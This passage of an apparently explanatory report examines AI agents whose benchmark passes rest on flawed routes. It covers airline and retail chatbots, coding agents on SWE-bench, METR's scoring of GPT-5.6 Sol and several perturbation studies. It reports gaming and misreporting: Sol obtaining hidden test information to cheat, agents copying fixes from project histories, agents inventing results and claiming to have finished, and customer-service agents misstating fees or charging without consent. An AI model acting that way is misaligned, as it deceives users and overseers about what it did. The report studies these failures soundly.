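Cao and colleagues found that violations are common among successful runs. They did not rerun the tasks with a different customer, price or policy, so their results do not show that the agents would fail under new conditions.

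Some of the violations harm the customer immediately, so they are failures that the score did not count rather than fragile successes. One customer expects a 5 pm flight and finds that it leaves at 11 pm, and another agrees to pay $69 but pays $209.

Other violations do little harm in the tested case but would probably cause a failure in a slightly different one:

| Violation | Why the run can still pass | Change that would expose it |
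|---|---|---|
| Mistral says Gold members get one free bag, although the policy allows three or four | The customer is asking about an upgrade | A Gold member asks what two bags will cost |
| o4-mini changes an account without checking the caller's identity | The caller owns the account | An impostor calls |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds prices itself and doesn't use the required calculator | The sum is right | A longer or harder calculation |
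| Kimi switches the payment method without asking | The customer is receiving a refund | The new flight costs more, so Kimi charges a card or gift card without consent |
| Kimi looks up the wrong reservation and transfers the customer to a human | The policy doesn't allow cancellation of the right one either | The customer is entitled to cancel |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message | The message doesn't affect the booking | Probably none |

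In each of the first five rows, the agent's mistake happens not to matter for that customer. The airline chatbot that guessed a passenger's baggage allowance was right for a similar reason. In the last row, the agent breaks a rule, but this is unlikely to affect any customer's booking.

Mistakes in actions that change the database deserve particular attention. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that each additional deviation in such an action reduced the odds of success on τ-bench by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks. A 92% reduction in odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 24%. This finding concerns failures on the original tasks, but it suggests that skipping an identity check is riskier before changing an account than before answering a general question. It is less informative about false statements, which don't change the database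 but can still lead a customer to buy the wrong ticket.

Researchers could test these predictions by changing one fact in each task, such as the customer's membership level, the fare difference or the deadline for free cancellation. If corrupt successes are fragile, agents that produced them should fail the altered tasks more often than agents that passed the originals without a violation.

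## Coding agents that pass the tests without a sound solution

τ-bench can check much of a customer-service agent's work by looking at a database. A coding benchmark has to find out whether a program now behaves correctly, so it runs tests on the program. SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, takes its problems from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before anyone fixed the problem. It has to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

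OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark scores a patch by running two sets of tests on the patched code. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and pass on correctly fixed code. Tests in the second set pass on both, so a failure there means the patch has broken something else. The agent sees none of these tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

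One SWE-bench problem involves a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that allowed usernames to end in an invisible line break. The faulty rule appeared in two places, one for usernames in plain English letters and one for usernames in any alphabet, and the correct patch changes both. If an agent changed only the rule for English letters and the tests covered only English usernames, the patch would pass, but websites would still accept bad usernames in other alphabets.

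An agent may also pass because it remembers the fix from its training data, in which case passing is poor evidence that it can repair a bug nobody has repaired before. Or it may find out what result the test expects and produce only that, without solving the problem. All these agents get the same score as one that found the fault and fixed it.

### Tests that are too weak

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then checked the tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed these twice. In one review, coding agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the 731) broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and the engineers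 judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more.

These figures count tasks where an incomplete fix could pass. To find out how many incomplete fixes did pass, evaluators have to run more thorough tests on the patches that passed the original ones. Few of those patches will fail if agents usually write complete fixes anyway.

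The other faults mostly make tasks too hard, because the tests require details that the task description never mentions or the description is misleading. Yet 80.3% of 731 tasks is about 587 passes, and by the agent-assisted count only 531 tasks were sound. At least 56 passes were therefore on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests can account for about 30 of the 56, or about 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, on tasks with unstated or misleading requirements. An agent could have inferred some of these requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but it could also have seen the answer before.

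OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it no longer recommends the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of the cases were judged unsolvable.

### Remembered and copied answers

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had already screened. In that earlier audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the description, and in 18.8% they checked features that the description left out.

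This audit was very unlikely to find weak tests, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and weak tests let models pass. The 59.4% figure mainly suggests that scores were too low.

A test that rejects most correct fixes favors a model that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a parameter of that name and the versions of Django that might have introduced it.

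OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some fixes or descriptions. For the username bug in Django, Gemini received only the problem's ID and replied with the corrected rule and the exact lines to change.

This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how many of their passes depended on having seen those answers. OpenAI says it found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen.

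An agent with access to the internet or to a project's full history can also look up the answer. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a study by Cursor, a coding tool maker. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Tasks the model passed with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of its original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell by a similar amount. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench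 Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories.

### How cheating changed one model's score from 11 hours to 270

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

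METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these runs. The last two columns of the table show why, using an invented example.

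| Treatment of cheating runs | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) | Example: success on 16-hour tasks | Example: time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 45% | 11 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 56% | 30 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 65% | 150 hours |

METR fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer, with length on a scale where each step doubles it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In one example, a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, the longest in the set, it solves 45%, cheats on 20% and fails the other 35%. If the cheating runs count as failures, the horizon is about 11 hours, which is within the range of the tasks. If they count as successes, the curve falls more slowly and the horizon is about 150 hours, which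 is 13 times as long and far outside that range.

Discarding the cheating runs doesn't solve the problem. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest, nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

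Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for predicting how useful a model will be, since a customer's project has no hidden test to exploit. But the resulting figure could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, or too high, if METR missed some cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

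### Agents that invent success after failing

Many agents also claim to have succeeded when they haven't. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Tests then check the final state of the computer. The study used 89 tasks, seven models and three kinds of agent software, and 1,184 of its 1,794 runs failed.

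Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run. Two people then independently reviewed the whole run, checked the evidence and settled the final labels. They found fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, or about 308. In these runs, the agent claimed a result or said it had finished, and backed the claim with fake evidence. For example, an agent that had to measure a program's speed but couldn't get the program to run might write a plausible number in the results file and report that it had finished.

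An agent can also wrongly report success without inventing anything. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent running on Gemini had to create a shared folder at a particular location and set its permissions. It tried to use `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, and got an error because `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder there. It created the folder inside its own home directory instead and then checked the permissions, which were correct but on the wrong folder. Someone who read only that final check could easily think the task was done.

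According to Zhao and colleagues, fabrication is a response to failure and doesn't cause it. In 84% of the cases, the agent began fabricating at or after the step from which it never recovered. But they identified that step in hindsight, and the fabrication itself may have ended the agent's chance of recovery, because an agent that fakes a result has usually stopped trying to get a real one. The typical fabrication began exactly at that step, which fits either explanation.

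All 308 of these runs failed their tests, because the study looked for fabrication only in failed runs. In the corrupt successes in customer service, by contrast, the false statement occurs in a run that passes. Weaker tests might have passed some of the 308, and a user with no tests would have only the agent's own report to rely on.

### Lucky passes

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also grades how an agent reached a passing patch. It covers runs on SWE-bench Verified by eight models, all using the OpenHands agent software. It calls a run a lucky pass if the patch passed the tests but the process scored poorly. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were rated lucky, 785 (69.1%) solid and 229 (20.2%) ideal.

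#### Merging good runs into a reference

Their software first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration at the start of a run but as verification if the agent has already edited that file. The software's labels matched the consensus of a panel of five engineers and two language models on 93.8% of the 192 steps where the panel had reached one.

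The software then merges five passing runs on the same task into one reference. If two agents search for the same function and read the same file but then edit different files, the reference has a single path for the shared steps and then splits into two branches. Similar steps count as the same, such as reading overlapping parts of a file or searching for the same text with different commands. The reference never includes the run that the software is scoring.

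A run gets a score out of 100 for how well it matches the reference and how orderly it was:

$$q = 0.25\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.18\,S + 0.12\,W + 0.10\,A + 0.10\,O$$

Each part ranges from 0 to 100. $C$ is the share of steps on the best-matching path that the run covers, and $H$ is its coherence. $S$ is the share of the kinds of work in the reference that the run also includes, $W$ is how closely the order of that work matches, and $A$ is how well the individual steps line up. $O$ is 100 if the patch passed and 0 if it failed. A passing run is called ideal if it scores 70 or above and lucky if it scores below 47.

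Coherence rewards moving forward, such as from exploring to editing, and penalises going back or repeating an edit blindly:

$$H = 100 \times \frac{\text{forward moves}}{\text{forward moves} + \text{backward moves}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{blind retries}}{\text{all transitions}}\right)$$

A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and three blind retries in 12 transitions scores $100 \times 0.75 \times 0.75$, or about 56.

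On one task, fixing a bug in the Python library Requests, Claude Opus 4.6 edited the code within four steps and stopped without running any tests. It scored 33 points, made up of 10 for passing, 3 for covering 12% of the reference path, 12.5 for a coherence of 50, and about 7.5 for the other parts. GPT-4o scored 88 after it found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes.

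#### Five kinds of lucky pass

Sahoo and colleagues sort the lucky passes into five categories:

| Category | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated attempts until one worked, wasting about 20 of 36 steps on average |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made what appears to be a partial fix |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a fix within eight steps and never checked it |
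| Divergent but valid | 15 | Used a sound approach that the reference didn't contain |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched for far longer than necessary |

The incomplete fixes are the most worrying because the fault would be in the patch itself. Sahoo and colleagues say these patches pass because the tests don't cover what is missing. But their software classifies a fix as incomplete based on how few of the reference's steps the agent took, without testing what the patch fails to do.

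One of the paper's examples raises doubts about this category. On the Requests task, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's code, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching without making an edit. Both runs are recorded as passes. SWE-bench is supposed to include tests that fail on unchanged code, so neither run should have passed. Either an edit is missing from the logs or the tests passed for an unrelated reason. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

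Other categories include patches that were probably fine. The 15 divergent runs used valid solutions, and leaving them out lowers the lucky rate to 9.4%. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made a correct one-line fix to Django and ran the tests successfully at step 43, then searched the same folders for another 57 steps, which wasted money but did not make the pass lucky.

#### How much the rates depend on the method

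| Model | Passing runs | Lucky | Most common kind of lucky pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 196 | 0.5% | Divergent but valid (1 of 1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 197 | 1.0% | Brute-force (2 of 2) |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 4.1% | Brute-force (2 of 3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 105 | 7.6% | Incomplete (5 of 8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 111 | 15.3% | Incomplete (12 of 17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 18.7% | Minimal and unverified (17 of 35) |
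| GPT-5.2-Codex | 155 | 19.4% | Incomplete (14 of 30) |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 23.2% | Brute-force (18 of 26) |

The differences between models are large, and they don't seem to come from some models solving easier tasks. On the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, the models rank in the same order by average quality score as they do on the full set.

The overall rate of 10.7% is less firm. The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, where it was roughly the best value for separating passing runs from failing ones, but the pilot's score used different weights and gave no points for passing. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from different runs and left out runs by the model they were scoring, the lucky rate was 8.3%.

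The term "lucky pass" also suggests more chaos than the data show. Sahoo and colleagues describe lucky passes as runs with blind retries, repeated setbacks, missing checks or work done in a confused order. Yet 44.5% of the ideal runs contained blind retries, compared with 39.3% of the lucky ones, and ideal runs were more than twice as likely to return to earlier work after a setback. Ideal runs tend to be longer, which gives them more opportunities for both. Blind retries wasted more steps in lucky runs, 11.4 compared with 2.7, but many lucky runs scored poorly simply because they were short and skipped steps that other agents took. Mistakes were also common in the Terminal-Bench study, where 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

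*ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) checks coding runs for 11 kinds of defect, such as repeated steps, steps whose results the agent never uses, and outdated text that takes up the model's memory. It calls a success reached through a poor process a "fragile success", and reports rates from 10.8% to 20.2% across 11 combinations of model and agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 12.1%, compared with only 1.0% for lucky passes in the other study. The two studies used different tasks and software, and they also defined a bad process differently. One of the 11 defects in *ProcCtrlBench* is an overlong set of standing instructions, which the agent didn't write and which has little bearing on whether its patch is correct.

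GPT-5.4's fragile-success rate also varied with the agent software, at 11.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 14.6% in OpenCode. Two people agreed only moderately on some of the defects before a third settled their disagreements, so small differences between systems mean little.

Sahoo and colleagues judged how the agents worked and did not test whether the lucky patches break more often than the others, so neither "lucky" nor "fragile" means that a patch later failed. A finished patch behaves the same way however the agent arrived at it. If Claude Opus 4.6's untested four-step edit to Requests was correct, it is as reliable as the same edit from an agent that ran every test. The danger in skipping the tests is that the agent won't notice if its next edit is wrong.

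## Whether a bad route to a right answer predicts later failure

In some of the seven cases, researchers removed whatever the success depended on and measured what happened, while in others they only found fault with how the system reached its answer.

| Case | What the success depended on | Change that removed it | How researchers exposed it | Did performance collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital models | Differences between hospitals; antibiotic orders | A new hospital; scoring only before treatment | Varying disease rates between hospitals; editing X-rays | Observed, though other differences explain part of it |
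| Taxi routes | Never leaving an efficient route | Forced detours | Detours, then a look at the activations | Observed |
| Word problems | Familiar phrasing; rules such as using every number | Irrelevant clauses; unusual sentence structures | Altered copies of the same problem | Observed in weaker models, mostly gone from leading ones on school problems |
| Questions about images | Clues in the text | Another patient's scan | Removing or swapping the image | Observed, to varying degrees |
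| Research agents | Testing at only one or two distances | A different distance | Recalculating results from the agents' own data | Observed for some explanations, inferred for other particle energies |
| Customer service | Customers whose requests didn't expose the mistake | None tested | Reading transcripts | Inferred |
| Coding | Weak tests; copied or remembered fixes | Blocking access to the fixes | Reviewing the tests and the runs | A moderate drop for copied fixes, inferred for lucky passes |

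The evidence of later failure is strongest where someone had identified the hidden cue or aid that the right answers depended on and could remove it. The most detailed evidence about bad routes comes from customer-service and coding runs that nobody tested again under new conditions. The table also can't show how often a bad route leads to failure, because people noticed these cases largely for their faults.

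"A bad route" also means different things in different rows. A flawed rule is a better reason to expect failure than a single untidy run. An X-ray model that relies on a hospital's mark applies the same rule to every image, so the flaw will affect later images too. A coding agent that repeats a command six times before fixing a bug may work quite differently on its next run.

### Changing the information an agent receives

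*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks that use several software applications. The researchers made 12 altered versions of every task. Each version changed one part of it: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. The change removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or introduced an error. A separate language model checked that the goal was the same and that an agent could still reach it.

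In one APEX-Agents task, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The buyer was worth $X = 17.1$ times its yearly earnings, and it was paying $Y = 4.5$ times earnings for a company that earned $Z = 466$ million dollars. If investors value the acquired earnings as highly as the buyer's own, the added value in millions is

$$(X - Y) \times Z = (17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6.$$

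In the altered version, the notes from an earlier conversation left out the 17.1. The figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, and it could also have asked the user. But it searched the deck only for the earnings figure, which its instructions mentioned. The user had asked it to hold the buyer's multiples constant, a hint that they mattered, but the agent dismissed this request as irrelevant. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097.0 million, which is the purchase price. The agent had shown on the unaltered task that it could do the reasoning.

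APEX-Agents tasks don't come with an earlier conversation, so a language model wrote a plausible one and then damaged it. If the agent had no notes at all in the unaltered run, it must have found the 17.1 by itself. The episode would then show that incomplete notes can mislead a capable agent, but not that its original success depended on good notes.

Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, several changes to procedures and several kinds of irrelevant material did similar damage.

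Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later work. Only 10 of the 30 runs came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points over 300 altered runs. Ten complete failures can account for about 3 of those points. The rest presumably came from partly correct work, which APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so the runs they read cover only a small part of the drop there.

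Each model attempted each version once, so some failures could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, chance is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures. The model passed 7 of the 25 original tasks, then failed 20 of the 84 altered versions of those 7 tasks and passed the other 64. Its score on all 300 altered runs also amounts to about 64 successes. It therefore passed almost no altered version of a task it had originally failed, whereas chance would usually produce some of those passes too.

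These results show that changed information can turn success into failure. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the original successful runs, so the results don't show that a bad route predicts which successes will fail.

### Orderly work on corrupted data

An agent can also follow a sensible route to a wrong answer. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into conversations of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps use earlier results. They ran eight models on the original conversations and on versions with a fault introduced along the way. When the fault was in the data, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 points, depending on the model. Progress, the share of steps in which the agent completed its current subtask, fell by less than 4 points.

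One problem compares the share of missense variants, which change a protein, in two groups of people. These variants make up 2 of 6 records from the parents in a control group and 2 of 19 from the patients, a difference of 22.8 percentage points. The researchers relabeled one of the parents' two missense records as "synonymous", meaning that the variant leaves the protein unchanged. The agent accepted the label, counted 1 in 6, and reported a difference of 6.1 points. Its later calculations were correct for the data it had accepted.

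Another field in the original record identified the variant as missense, so an agent that compared the two fields might have noticed the conflict. Other faults give the agent nothing to compare. In a problem about dating fossil wood, Lyu and colleagues removed the carbon-14 activity of living wood, 15.3 decays per minute. The agent assumed 15.0 and got 15,200 years when the expected answer was 15,400. If it had happened to assume 15.3, it would have been right, though nothing in the problem supported that figure. Asking for the missing figure would have been better, but the accuracy measure only rewards an agent that reaches the original answer. The researchers checked that each fault was plausible and of the intended type, but they don't list a check that an agent could still solve the problem.

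Accuracy falls more than progress partly because of how the two are calculated. One serious error can fail a whole task, whereas progress is averaged over steps and so falls slowly. With faulty data, average accuracy fell by 44 points, but the share of steps with correct information fell by only 8 and the share with valid reasoning by 14. Averaging doesn't explain the whole gap, because progress fell by only about 2 points, much less than the other two step-level measures. An agent's steady progress is therefore weak evidence that its data are sound.

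The accuracy measure also makes it hard to tell whether bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues count a task as correct only if a human and an AI judge agree that the final answer is right and the process is valid. A right answer reached by bad reasoning therefore counts as a failure, and such answers may account for some of the measured falls in accuracy.

Across all 13 types of fault, 83% of the effects that spread beyond the step where they first appeared were still present at the end. With faulty data, 58% of failures did not appear until at least two steps after the fault, so a check immediately after the bad data arrived would have missed them.

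### Whether stronger models hold up better

More capable models seem to be somewhat more robust, but the evidence is weak. Xu and colleagues compared each model's percentage loss with its score on a general capability index. On average, the three highest-scoring models lost less than half as much as the others, but with only ten models the association wasn't statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4% of its score on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 47%, although the two models differ by only one point on the index.

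Lyu and colleagues found that a higher score on the original problems didn't guarantee a smaller loss. After they introduced a false scientific premise, the ranking of three models changed:

| Model | Accuracy on original problems (%) | Accuracy with a false premise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 72.2 |

This doesn't contradict the weak trend Xu and colleagues found, because a high score on one test isn't the same as general capability. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of their ten models on the capability index. Among the eight models Lyu and colleagues tested, it lost the least accuracy from faults in the problem description, the evidence and the reasoning. It had no such advantage when the fault pushed the agent towards an unjustified conclusion, for example by citing the opinion of unnamed experts.

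### When an ordinary score is a good guide

A developer choosing between models usually cares more about which will do best after conditions change than about how much accuracy each will lose. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) showed that ordinary test scores often predict this well. Among the many image classifiers it compared, those that did better on ordinary tests generally did better on tests from a different source, and the two sets of scores lay close to a straight line once rescaled. All the models could lose accuracy on the second set of tests and still keep their ranking.

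The agents that Xu and colleagues tested partly fit this pattern. Across the ten models, the correlation between scores on the original and altered tasks, calculated from their published results, is 0.97 on Toolathlon and 0.71 on APEX-Agents. A correlation of 1 would mean the original score predicted the altered score perfectly. These figures come from only 25 tasks per benchmark. Because the altered tasks are versions of the originals, entirely new tasks might also give lower correlations.

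Even a high correlation between original and altered scores doesn't help much in choosing between models with similar original scores. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but they scored 54.1 and 36.4 on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score, 88.0, but came seventh on the altered tasks. The 50 near-identical image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained also had similar scores on the standard test but different scores on altered images.

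Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including some artificially corrupted images and a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. The two-hospital example would be another, because removing the irrelevant cue reverses the ranking. A ranking is more likely to hold after a change if the better models' higher scores come from using something that still works.

#### Patterns that people find meaningless

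A model's use of a strange-looking pattern doesn't prove that its success is accidental. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but enough that a neural network put them in a different category. They then labelled each photograph with that category, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly the whole collection looked mislabelled.

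A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns must therefore have been associated with the right categories in those photographs too, even though people couldn't recognise them.

Such patterns can still be fragile, because someone can change them without changing what a person sees. The experiment separates whether a pattern makes sense to people from whether it will persist where the model is used. The metal token on an X-ray makes sense to a radiographer but stops predicting pneumonia at another hospital, while a faint texture that nobody understands may be present wherever there are cats. Richens and Everitt's causal-model theorem doesn't rule out reliance on such a pattern, since it concerns agents that must cope with a very wide range of changes.

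#### Answers that can be checked in full

For some answers, the route makes no difference. Suppose a language model fails a hundred times to prove a theorem and gives a false explanation of its strategy, but then finds a proof and writes it in a formal language. A proof-checking program can verify every step without any information about how the model found the proof. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions.

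Somebody must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because a model could prove an easier one. The proof is also weak evidence of whether the model will prove the next theorem. A user who needs only this result can ignore how the model reached it, but a company that plans to use the model for a year of similar work has reason to examine the route.

Most answers in the seven cases can't be checked completely. The less of an answer a check covers, the more useful it is to know how the system reached that answer.

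### Correct answers that the evidence doesn't support

A bad route can predict failure quite precisely if researchers know when it will go wrong. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations and check whether each agent had computed the right value, seen it and chosen it.

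In one question, the right answer was a pH of 2.751, and the simulator's report gave that value. The agent, running on GPT-5.1, had received the report's table of contents but didn't open the report. Instead, it read 2.75065 from a second file it had asked the simulator to write, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750.

Cutting off digits often gives the same result as rounding, so an agent that cuts off digits instead of rounding can still answer many questions correctly. When the two methods led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35. The three GPT models were right at least 99% of the time when they were given the value as printed in the report, but only 66% to 75% of the time when they were given only the longer number.

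Zhang and colleagues also showed that the route caused the errors. Telling GPT-5.4 agents to answer from the report raised their accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%. Telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 agents to round correctly did not consistently improve their results.

#### How often unsupported answers are right

Agents sometimes chose the right option without ever seeing the right value. These unsupported answers, as Zhang and colleagues call them, made up between 5% and 31% of the correct numerical answers from the Claude and GPT agents. In most cases, the agent's simulation produced none of the four options, and the agent picked the nearest one. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to correct the simulation instead. When GPT-5.1 received the full report and picked the nearest option anyway, it was right about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

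A second experiment gives a similar figure. The researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, gave it the report and let it finish without running anything else. On the 84 questions where the report contained the right value, it answered correctly 94% of the time. The published totals imply that on the other 47 questions it was right in about 44 of 141 attempts, or 31%. The report may still have supported some of those answers, if the agent worked out the right value from other numbers in it.

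Whether the report contained the right value therefore strongly predicts whether GPT-5.2 answered correctly. The final answer doesn't show whether the value was there, since a supported answer and a lucky one look identical. Repeating the question might not show it either, because an agent that makes the same mistake in its simulation every time will get the same lucky answer. That agent should do much worse on new questions, where the nearest option is usually wrong.

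The scoring encourages these guesses, because an agent gains nothing by admitting that its simulation matched no option. An experienced PHREEQC user who took 75 of the questions was allowed to decline. The user declined 13 and got 60 of the other 62 right. Some agents got more questions right in total, but their answers didn't show which ones were guesses.

### Grading the route before changing the task

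To test directly whether bad routes predict later failure, researchers would take only successful runs and grade how the agent reached each answer. They would then change the tasks and compare how often the agent failed after sound runs and after flawed ones. None of the studies of the seven cases did this. Sahoo and colleagues, who graded the lucky passes in coding, propose a related experiment as future work. They would train one copy of a model on passing runs chosen for their quality and another on the same number of passing runs chosen at random, then test both on new tasks.

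*Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) comes fairly close to that experiment. Two models demonstrated the same 107 practice tasks, and every demonstration passed the same check. The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, took a median of 17 turns, while Qwen3-32B took 4. The researchers added one set of demonstrations or the other to the same training data, then tested the trained models with agent software that the demonstrations hadn't used. The score was 63.5 without any demonstrations, 52.5 with the smaller model's and 70.2 with the larger model's.

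This shows that successful runs can differ greatly in value as training examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of tidiness, because demonstrations by two different models differ in more than length. It also concerns a model trained on the runs, and an agent that wanders before it succeeds might do just as well on its next task if it isn't trained on that wandering.

Flaws in successful runs may also be too common to serve as a warning by themselves. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Of 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) contained at least one departure from the expected path or one loop in which the agent made no progress. Failed runs were less stable on average, but the comparison was between runs that had already ended, so it doesn't show that an unstable success leads to a later failure.

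A model's behaviour can also change while it keeps succeeding. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. After a change to the camera, two models' movements in successful attempts became jerkier, by a median of 24% for one and 35% for the other. Some models had similar success rates after the change, though their movements had changed by very different amounts. A larger change in movement might be an early sign of failure, but similar success rates don't show that it is.

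A direct test would also have to account for difficulty, because hard tasks tend to produce both untidy runs and later failures. Suppose an agent passes 100 easy tasks, 10 of them with a flawed process, and 100 hard tasks, 50 of them with a flawed process. After a change, it fails 10% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, whatever its process was before:

| Original run | Easy tasks failed after the change | Hard tasks failed after the change | Total failed |
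|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1 of 10 | 20 of 50 | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Sound | 9 of 90 | 20 of 50 | 29 of 140 (21%) |

Judging by the totals, a flawed process seems to make later failure much more likely, but in this example it makes no difference. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need several successful runs of each task, some flawed and some sound. They could then continue from what each run left behind, such as its code, notes or chosen measure, and compare how often the two groups fail after the same change.

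## Watching an agent in use for signs that its success will not last

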